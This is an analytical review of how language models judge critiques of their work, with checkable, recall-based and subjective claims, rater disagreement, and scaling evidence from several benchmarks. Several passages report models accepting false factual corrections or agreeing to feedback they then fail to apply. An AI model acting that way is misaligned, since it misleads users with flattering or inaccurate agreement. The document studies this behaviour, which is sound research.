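Suppose a model writes a newspaper essay arguing that a city should make its buses free. An editor finds the essay unconvincing and gives five reasons.

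| The editor's objection | How the model could judge it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| There are no figures after the opening paragraph | Look for figures | Checkable |
| Paragraph three says drivers won't give up their cars, but the conclusion promises less traffic | Compare the two passages | Mostly checkable |
| Tallinn made public transport free for its residents in 2013, not 2003 | Remember the date | Recall-based |
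| The story about the old man at the bus stop is sentimental | No agreed procedure | Subjective |
| Most readers will stop reading at that story | Try the essay on readers, which the model can't do | Has an answer the model can't check |

The second objection is mostly, but not fully, checkable because the essay's prediction that traffic will fall might rest on some other reason, such as fewer taxis. The fifth is a prediction about what readers will do, though it sounds like a matter of taste.

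The label "subjective domain" hides these differences. If researchers classed the essay as a subjective task and recorded only whether the model accepted the editor's critique, they couldn't tell a model that corrected the date from one that only cut the story. A good response might correct the date but keep the story.

### What "valid" could mean

It is hard to say what would make a critique valid when it calls a work sentimental, advice too cautious, or a research plan unambitious.

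One answer is that a critique is valid if experts would agree with it. Researchers like this definition because they can collect expert opinions and count them. However, experts may agree because they share the tastes of their time. Editors of another period might have loved the old man at the bus stop, and a critic whose view experts accepted only later would count as wrong until then.

Whether a critique is valid could instead depend on the author's stated aims. The story is probably a fault if the author wants to persuade sceptical accountants, but it may be the best thing in the essay if the author wants to move people. This definition turns many questions of taste into questions about what works, but it also makes any criticism of the aim itself invalid. For example, it would be invalid to point out that a research plan answers a question that isn't worth asking, even if the plan is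 a perfect way to answer it.

A critique could also count as valid if it still convinces people after the author's best reply. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* used exchanges like this for mathematical answers, where a critic could end the dispute by producing a counterexample. Nobody can produce a counterexample to a charge of sentimentality, so the better debater may win. Models may judge such debates poorly. In Avena and colleagues' experiment, fluent but wrong explanations often misled them even about elementary probability.

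The three definitions can lead to different verdicts on the same critique, so a model's accuracy on subjective critiques depends partly on which definition the researchers chose.

### How disagreement between raters limits the score

Most researchers use expert agreement as the standard, so disagreements among the experts limit what they can measure. Suppose there are 100 critiques of essays, and most experts would accept 50 of them after careful thought. A single expert labels all 100 as valid or invalid, and disagrees with the majority on one in five. The table shows how two other judges would score against those labels.

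| Judge | Accepts critiques labelled valid | Accepts critiques labelled invalid | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always matches the majority view | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| A second expert, as reliable as the first | 68% | 32% | 0.9 |

The model in the first row makes no mistakes, so its true d′ has no upper limit, but the highest value we can measure with these labels is 1.7. The two experts agree with each other 68% of the time, which is the human level on this test. A model that judged better than a single expert could score up to 80%.

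The calculation assumes that a majority view exists and that the experts depart from it independently. If they share a prejudice, they will agree more often, and a model with the same prejudice will score well. If they disagree because they want different things from an essay, the model can improve its score only by learning the labeler's preferences.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict expert opinion about proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs.

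The researchers often disagreed about which of two proposals was better. Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred a proposal, others shared that preference 53% of the time, close to chance. Overall agreement was no higher after discussion (49%), but it reached 68% for preferences that a researcher then held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often a proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

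Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. The other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing, and the lowest got about 41%.

Baig and colleagues got the 77% by drawing a score for each proposal at random from the researchers who hadn't discussed it with the one who supplied the label, then comparing the two scores. It therefore isn't the score of researchers who took the same test. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. By the reasoning of the essay example, 77% agreement would mean each researcher matches a common view about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge of that view would score about 87%.

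With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of them used up to ten times. The results suggest that Fable 5 does worse than the researchers, but they barely distinguish it from guessing. The best of 19 guessing models could easily reach 60%. The sample is too small to rank the other models. The ten researchers came from two organisations and may not represent their field, let alone other fields.

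Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance here, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

A model can score badly because it applies a different standard from the experts. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models explained their choices by how well a proposal answered the question in 42% of cases for these 18 pairs, compared with 5% for the others, although the instructions had told both the researchers and the models not to focus on this. When the question was left out of the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. The models seem to have judged how well each proposal fit a stated aim, while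 the labels recorded experts' opinions of the proposals as a whole.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. More reasoning did seem to help Fable 5, which scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the maximum. But the difference was only 11 pairs, and none of the other four models tested this way improved consistently.

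The discussions also show why experts disagree about the quality of a research plan, which seems subjective. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify the causes, so the percentages are rough. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. In 23% they made different predictions, for instance about whether a technique would work in new settings. Just 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease of completion, which is the only clearly subjective cause of the four. Rereading the proposal would settle the misreadings, a search would help with the earlier work, and experiments could test many of the predictions.

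Researchers can avoid expert opinion when a research decision has a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments for eight AI research problems and had a separate coding agent run them. The score depends on how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

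This doesn't contradict the low scores on *TASTE*, because judging a proposal in advance is a different task from designing experiments and learning from each result. But both studies claim to measure research taste, and only one depends on experts agreeing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

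### What sways model judges

Two judges can identify the same qualities in an answer and still disagree about whether it is good. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated which qualities judges identify from how much weight they give them. In the study, 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail.

When two models preferred different answers, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. In one case, 19 models split 11 to 8 over which of two home workout plans was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent verdicts found the first more insightful. In a small study of 21 cases, seven human raters agreed on attributes 92.8% of the time but on the better answer only 57.6% of the time. Those cases were chosen because models disagreed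 about them, so they may not be typical.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma-4-31B gave more to following instructions than to correctness. When the researchers kept each model's observations but adjusted the weights to suit the people or benchmarks that supplied the labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

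The experiment suggests how a model might misjudge a critique, although it didn't involve critiques. "This plan is too vague" combines the claim that the plan is vague with the claim that vagueness matters here. A model that gives little weight to specificity could accept the first claim and still reject the critique. The user could then be more persuasive by explaining why specificity matters than by repeating that the plan is vague.

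Despite high average agreement, models also sometimes disagreed about things that have a right answer, even in a collection of answers assembled to study subjectivity. When two models preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

Features unrelated to quality can also affect a model's judgements. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen numerical scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and 0.74 to 1.48. They converted the scores to a common 100-point scale and compared them with the 0-to-5 scores. The difference exceeded ten points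 for 19.9% of scores on tasks that call for judgement, such as writing, and 11.8% on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics.

That supports the idea that judgements are less stable when a model has nothing definite to check, but the grouping of tasks is questionable. IFEval was counted as a judgement task, although it tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions, which is largely checkable. It was also the least stable task in that group, at 26.0%. Without it, the average for the judgement tasks falls to 17.9%, still higher than the average for the verifiable tasks.

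### When to defer to the user

If a user says "I find this story sentimental", the model has little reason to argue, because the user knows better than the model what they find sentimental. Deferring is then a sensible use of evidence, not sycophancy. The same is true of many of the personal choices that Yang and colleagues tested, such as a bath or a walk.

The argument applies only to claims about the user. Someone who says that most readers will dislike the story is predicting how other people will react. Similarly, a job applicant may want a jokey covering letter because "employers love jokes". The model can write the letter, since the applicant is entitled to choose, but it has no reason to agree that employers love jokes. The user's preference also counts for less when other people bear the consequences, as when someone wants to cut a colleague's reservations from a joint report.

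Deference can also defeat the purpose of asking. Suppose a user asks whether a poem is good enough for a magazine, gets a lukewarm reply and insists that the poem is brilliant. The user wanted an opinion other than their own, so if the model defers and agrees, its new reply is worthless, even though nobody can prove it wrong.

When a critique is subjective, a model can make a change without agreeing that it was needed. For example, it can cut the old man from the bus essay because the user wants him gone, and still say that it thought the story worked. Researchers who count both making the change and agreeing with the critique as acceptance can't tell whether the model was being helpful or insincere.

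*RefuteBench* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2024) is an early comparison of how models respond to feedback on writing and feedback on facts, and it covers seven models. For emails, a simulated user asked for a change that was easy to verify, such as a different format or a particular signature. For factual questions, the user gave a deliberately false correction, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. GPT-4 judged whether each reply accepted the feedback. The user then asked for the same email again, or for another email to which the feedback also applied.

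| Model | Accepted email feedback | Applied it to the same email | Applied it to another email | Accepted a false correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 81% | 70% | 83% |
| Claude 2 | 95% | 68% | 54% | 98.5% |
| ChatGPT | 92% | 47% | 50% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 82% | 42% | 22% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 50% | 34% | 8% |

The models agreed to changes much more often than they made them. They also did not reliably retain feedback. After further conversation, GPT-4 applied it to the same email only 59% of the time. All the email requests were reasonable, so these figures measure how often the models took up feedback. The changes were also easy to verify, so the figures are weak evidence of how models handle a complaint about tone.

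Yan and colleagues describe models that don't follow feedback as stubborn. That is fair for the emails, where the user is entitled to choose the signature, but a model is right to refuse to say that DiCaprio is Syrian. Claude 2 accepted nearly everything, while ChatGPT and Mistral-7B accepted most of the preferences and few of the false facts. Claude 2 therefore did far better than ChatGPT by the benchmark's standard, even though ChatGPT separated preferences from false facts, which is what matters here. Some models may have treated the false corrections as a request to play along, which would make their acceptance less serious.

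Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model, fixed most of the problems that users raised in the real conversations Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied. Those conversations covered much more than writing, and the result doesn't show whether the model agreed with the complaints or just did what the users asked.

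## Whether scale helps most where checking is possible

A larger model can carry out longer checks without slipping, and it has also stored more facts. Either change could help it judge critiques. The scaling hypothesis is that the improvement from small models to large ones is greater for checkable claims than for recall-based or subjective ones. With d′ as the measure of discrimination, the gain for each kind of claim is:

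gain = d′ of the large model − d′ of the small model

The hypothesis is true if this gain is larger for checkable claims than for each of the other two kinds. It could be false even if large models judge objections to sums far better than objections to dates, because small models might have the same advantage.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Suppose a small model judges 90% of critiques correctly in mathematics and 60% on facts, and a large model reaches 97% and 75%. The gain is larger on facts if we count percentage points (15 versus 7), but larger in mathematics if we count the share of errors removed (70% versus 37.5%).

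| Measure of the gain | Mathematics (90% → 97%) | Facts (60% → 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7 | 15 |
| Log-odds | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| d′, for a model with no leaning | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| Share of mistakes eliminated | 70% | 37.5% |

Percentage points are the right measure of how many more critiques the large model will judge correctly, but they are a poor test of the hypothesis because a model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points. The log-odds of an accuracy p, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), keeps growing as mistakes become rare.

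The d′ measure has no such ceiling, but when accuracy is near 100%, a few lucky verdicts on easy sums could look like a large gain. Researchers should therefore choose critiques that even the large model sometimes misjudges.

Unreliable labels also hide improvement on subjective claims. In the essay critique example, each expert label had a one in five chance of differing from the majority view. If scale raised a model's true d′ against the majority view from 1 to 3, its measured d′ would rise only from about 0.6 to 1.4, so scale would seem to help much less than it did.

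### Early comparisons across subjects

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied scale and critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained five models to answer questions, criticise and revise answers, and judge whether a critique was valid and helpful. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Human reviewers found faults in over 85% of the weakest model's answers but under 70% of the strongest model's. The faults in stronger models' answers were harder to criticise, yet these models still wrote helpful critiques of their own faulty answers more often than the weaker ones did.

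Saunders and colleagues also tried four tasks on which a program could decide whether a critique was valid: adding six-digit numbers, solving SAT problems, putting words in alphabetical order, and answering multiple-choice questions about a text. Larger models generally criticised their own answers better on these tasks too, but less consistently than on summaries. This seems to go against the hypothesis, because a sum is much easier to check than a summary, but the comparison is about writing critiques rather than judging them, and people judged the critiques of summaries while programs judged the rest. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the improvement with scale was a fundamental trend.

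One of their results comes closer to testing how well models judge critiques. A model revised summaries better when it first wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful. This suggests that the larger models could tell better critiques from worse ones, though the results are noisy and revision barely worked in the small models.

The same experiments show that a model may detect a flaw without being able to explain it. Saunders and colleagues had each model choose between two of its own answers, either by judging whether each was flawed or by comparing how severe a critique it could write of each. Judging led to better choices on summaries and SAT problems, while critiques led to better choices on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the difference stayed about the same at every scale, so larger models were no better at explaining the flaws they detected.

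Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models estimate the probability that their own answers were right. Self-evaluation generally improved with model size on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and programming. Scale therefore seemed to help models judge recall-based claims as well, though they were judging their own answers rather than critiques.

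Two benchmarks are called CriticBench. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, which covered mathematics, code and general questions, and found that the ability to judge answers often appeared only in sufficiently large models. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on five kinds of reasoning. Models that answered better also tended to criticise and correct better, and corrections worked best on tasks that relied on logic. Neither finding establishes that size helps more when answers can be checked, since size could help equally on every kind of task while logic tasks remain the easiest to correct.

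### What models gain by filtering their own answers

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*. Each model answered every question 128 times, judged its own answers and discarded the ones it rated poorly. The researchers then calculated two numbers:

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

relative gap = average over questions of (accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers) / (1 − accuracy of all the answers)

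Suppose a model gives five answers to one question and three are right, so its accuracy is 60%. It keeps three answers, of which two are right, so accuracy rises to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points. Accuracy could have risen by at most 40 points, so the relative gap is about 17%.

Song and colleagues used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The table shows their results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The models explained their judgement of each answer, scored the answer from 1 to 10, and kept answers that scored at least 8.

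| Parameters | Accuracy of all answers | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap grew with the computation used in training, both on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation. They describe the growth as steady, though the 7-billion-parameter model in the table falls below the 4-billion one. The plain gap showed no clear trend.

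But a growing relative gap doesn't show that discrimination improved. A hypothetical judge that always accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.1. The table shows what happens when this judge filters answers to questions of differing difficulty.

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of the answers kept | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 9% |
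| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 75% | 85.7% | 10.7 | 43% |

Although the judge never improves, the relative gap more than quadruples because more of the answers are right to begin with. Larger models answer more questions correctly, so their relative gap would tend to rise even if they judged answers no better than small models do.

Song and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, where one model judged another's answers. When the Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the answers, filtering by the smallest model in the family added 0.1 points and filtering by the 72-billion-parameter model added 15.1. Both models judged the same answers, so the larger one must have judged them differently, but it may have been just stricter rather than better, because a stricter judge usually keeps a larger share of right answers. The gain from the 72-billion-parameter model's filtering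 also shrank as the answers got better, from 21.6 points on the smallest model's answers to 2.3 on its own.

The results were more dramatic on Sudoku. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four puzzles, each with a single solution. Filtering raised accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% for the largest Qwen-2 model and from 1.7% to 7.2% for the largest Llama-3.1, but most models gained nothing, including several of similar size, such as the largest Llama-3. Song and colleagues suggest that models had seen plenty of mathematical checking in training but little checking of Sudoku.

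### No gap on factual questions

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, filtering added less than one point at every model size and often made results worse. The models judged these answers by a quicker method, in which they gave no explanation and the researchers measured the probability they assigned to the word "Correct". This method was also less reliable on GSM8K, which could make the comparison with mathematics unfair. The next table therefore uses the quick method for both subjects, with each model keeping the 20% of its answers that it rated highest.

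| Family, smallest → largest model | Gap on GSM8K | Gap on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5, 0.5 → 72 billion | −1.4 → 4.8 | −0.6 → −0.8 |
| Qwen-2, 0.5 → 72 billion | 3.4 → 2.4 | −0.1 → 0.3 |
| Llama-2, 7 → 70 billion | 2.2 → 4.9 | −1.0 → 0.3 |
| Llama-3, 8 → 70 billion | 5.3 → 4.5 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 → 70 billion | 4.6 → 6.8 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Yi-1.5, 6 → 34 billion | 4.3 → 6.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |

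In every family, the largest model gained more from filtering in mathematics than on facts. The evidence that this difference widens with size is weaker. The mathematics gap grew in four families and shrank in two, although the relative gap grew in all six.

The factual result seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can often recognise facts they can't state. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had seen these facts often enough to both recognise and state them. It is hard to believe that the models had learned most of the facts that well, since none answered more than 46% of Natural Questions correctly, though strict marking may have understated what they knew.

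A better explanation is that the two studies measured different abilities. Filtering helps only if a model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. If a model names the same wrong city 128 times and judges it wrong each time, filtering can't help because there is no right answer to keep. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B distinguished its right trivia answers from its wrong ones fairly well, but it always gave its most probable answer, so its gap would have been zero on the measure used by Song and colleagues.

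Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, supplied the true value and a false one. A model could recognise a fact it would never have produced in 128 attempts. A user who offers a correction puts the model in the same position. The absence of a gap on Natural Questions therefore doesn't show that large models are no better than small ones at judging factual corrections.

The Natural Questions result still sets a limit. If a tenth of the questions had been about half-known facts, and filtering had raised accuracy on those from 30% to 50%, the overall gap would have been 2 points, more than any model achieved. Either few of the facts were half-known, or the models were worse at identifying their own right answers than supplied ones, or the quick method of judging failed to capture their knowledge. Researchers could find out which by having the same models both filter their own answers and judge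 supplied ones.

### Larger models also judge facts better

Davidson and colleagues tested three model sizes in each of two commercial families, so their results for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers can also be compared by size. The figures below are for low reasoning effort.

| Model | Values stated correctly | True values accepted | False values accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
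| GPT 5.4 nano (small) | 0% | 49% | 71% | −0.6 |
| GPT 5.4 mini (medium) | 30% | 71% | 46% | 0.7 |
| GPT 5.4 (large) | 45% | 82% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (small) | 36% | 78% | 44% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium) | 62% | 89% | 25% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (large) | 65% | 82% | 17% | 1.9 |

The gains are large, at least between the small and medium models, but d′ hardly changed from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Smaller models rarely stated correctly a fact that the largest model in their family had missed, which fits the idea that size mainly adds stored facts. So a strong version of the hypothesis, that scale helps only where models can check, is wrong.

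The study doesn't rule out the weaker version, because it has no checkable claims for comparison. The companies also don't publish the sizes of these models, and the smaller ones were trained partly to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation. GPT 5.4 nano's negative d′ is also odd, because it means the model did worse than random guessing.

Davidson and colleagues also report a raw gap, which is a model's average rate of correct verdicts minus the rate at which it states the fact correctly. This measure can make small models look best even when they judge poorly. The gap is widest for GPT 5.4 nano, at 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the full GPT 5.4, because nano stated no values correctly. Nano's verdicts were right only 39% of the time.

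More capable models haven't always judged checkable claims better either. GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b had about the same d′ on the informal proofs that Kong and colleagues collected, though these models differ in much more than size.

### Studies of many models

Lu and colleagues used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as graders. Larger models gave more accurate verdicts and consistently rejected fewer right answers. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers followed no regular pattern and often rose with size. If we treat each verdict as a response to the critique "this answer is wrong", larger models accepted fewer invalid critiques but often accepted fewer valid ones too. This is partly a change in criterion, so better discrimination doesn't account for all of the improvement in accuracy.

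These trends with size are averages over all nine benchmarks, and the finding that verification helps more in mathematics and logic than on factual questions is an average over models. Neither average shows whether size helped more in mathematics, which is what the hypothesis is about.

Lu and colleagues also found that the strongest families gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, which seems to contradict the growing relative gap in the earlier study. They suggest, plausibly, that these models already check their work while answering, which leaves fewer errors for a later check to find. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model can use such phrases without checking anything, but if the explanation is right, the gain from filtering could shrink as a model gets better at checking.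 Similarly, when Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on the answers they had kept, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every model size.

Filtering worked better when the judge came from a different model family than the model that wrote the answers. The judge accepted wrong answers more often when the answers it was grading were more similar to its own solutions. A large model could therefore be good at testing a user's claims but poor at detecting its own mistakes, even on the same kind of problem.

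Difficulty may matter as much as subject. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested GPT-4o and 14 open models on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems that required reasoning about a text. Every model answered the problems and judged answers from all the models. The judges recognised right answers more often on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they caught wrong ones. Wrong answers were harder to catch when they came from stronger models.

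Zhou and colleagues then compared how well models solved problems with how well they judged answers. On medium-difficulty problems, better solvers were steadily better judges. On easy problems, solving ability made little difference, and on hard ones the relationship was uneven. In some cases GPT-4o was no more useful as a judge than the far weaker Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

Differences in difficulty between test sets could falsely suggest that scale helps most where checking is possible. If a mathematics test consists mostly of medium-difficulty problems, while a factual test mixes facts that every model knows with facts that none knows, larger models would improve more on the mathematics test even if checkability made no difference. Researchers therefore have to match the difficulty of the two sets before comparing them.

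### Four changes that usually come together

A large new model usually differs from a small old one in more than size. Developers let the new model reason for longer, train it on more problems that a program can grade, and train it to resist users who are wrong. Any of these changes could make it look as though scale helps most where checking is possible.

Size may help especially with factual claims, because a model with more parameters can store more of what it reads, and a small model can't recognise a date it never retained. Size may also help a model carry out a check, as in Sudoku, where only some of the largest models benefited. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

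Extra reasoning effort favours checkable claims more clearly than scale does. At maximum reasoning, two models stopped adopting wrong answers to puzzles and equations, but extra effort helped little on factual questions once models were reasoning a little. Comparing a small model that answers at once with a large one that reasons for several minutes therefore mostly measures the difference in reasoning effort.

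A larger gain for checkable claims might come from what developers can train models on. They can train a model on huge numbers of mathematics problems because a program can grade the answers, but no program can decide whether an essay is sentimental. Factual answers are also easy to grade against a reference, but learning one date doesn't help a model know another, whereas learning to substitute a value into an equation lets it do so in any equation.

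Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that such training matters at a fixed size. They compared base models with reasoning-trained versions of the same size. Average problem-solving accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models were also more useful as judges of other families' answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers. Training after the base stage can also hide the effect of size. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and instruction-following versions of Qwen-2.5, the relative gap no longer rose steadily with model size.

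Training against sycophancy often changes the criterion more than d′, as in the experiments that made Llama-3.1-8B reject right and wrong corrections alike. This shift can look like better judgement, especially in mathematics if developers mostly train models to defend answers to problems with known solutions. It is therefore hard to interpret results like those on the truss problems, where recent models that solved nearly all the problems still differed widely in how often they upheld correct work under pressure.

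Newer models did poorly at choosing between research proposals in *TASTE*, which seems to fit the hypothesis because that task is largely subjective. But the sample is small, and the study didn't vary model size while holding the other three changes fixed.

### An experiment that would decide the question

Researchers would need several sizes of one model family, all trained on the same data in the same way, and many existing families don't meet this requirement. The smaller Qwen 3 models, for example, learned from larger ones after their initial training, so they may have picked up some of the larger models' tendencies. Base models avoid part of this problem, but they follow instructions less reliably. The best-controlled option would be to give base models of at least four sizes the same further training.

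Every model would judge critiques of the same answers. If each model judged critiques of its own answers, the larger models would face subtler errors and so a harder test. The researchers could present each answer as the model's earlier reply, so that the model would still have to defend it or give it up.

Each answer would contain one fault and one comparable sound part. A valid critique would name the fault, and an invalid one would object to the sound part. Both would have the same style and confidence.

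| Kind of claim | The model's answer | Valid critique | Invalid critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | A train that leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes arrives at 16:15, and three £14 tickets cost £42 | The train arrives at 16:25 | The tickets cost £45 |
| Recall-based | The Erie Canal opened in 1835 and the Suez Canal in 1869 | The Erie Canal opened in 1825 | The Suez Canal opened in 1859 |
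| Subjective | A letter of condolence that opens with a joke and closes with an offer of help | The joke is out of place | The offer of help is out of place |

Because both critiques concern the same answer, a model couldn't do well just by accepting critiques whenever it had low confidence in the answer as a whole. For the subjective claims, "valid" would have to mean that a large panel of readers agreed with the critique. The researchers would also need to measure how often the panel's members agreed with each other and correct d′ for their disagreement, since noisy labels would otherwise bias the results towards the hypothesis.

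The critiques of checkable claims and of facts also have to be equally difficult to judge. The researchers could choose critiques of each kind on which the smallest model has a d′ of about 1, using one set to find the right difficulty and a fresh set for the test. The checkable claims should vary in how many steps they take to check, and the facts in how much the training data covers them.

The researchers would then run the test with the same limit on reasoning for models of every size, and repeat it with other limits. They would also repeat it after training the models on automatically graded problems, and separately after training them to resist wrong objections. If d′ rose more with size for the checkable claims than for the other two kinds while the reasoning limit and training stayed fixed, the hypothesis would be right. If the difference appeared only when the larger models also reasoned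 for longer or had extra training, size would not be the cause.
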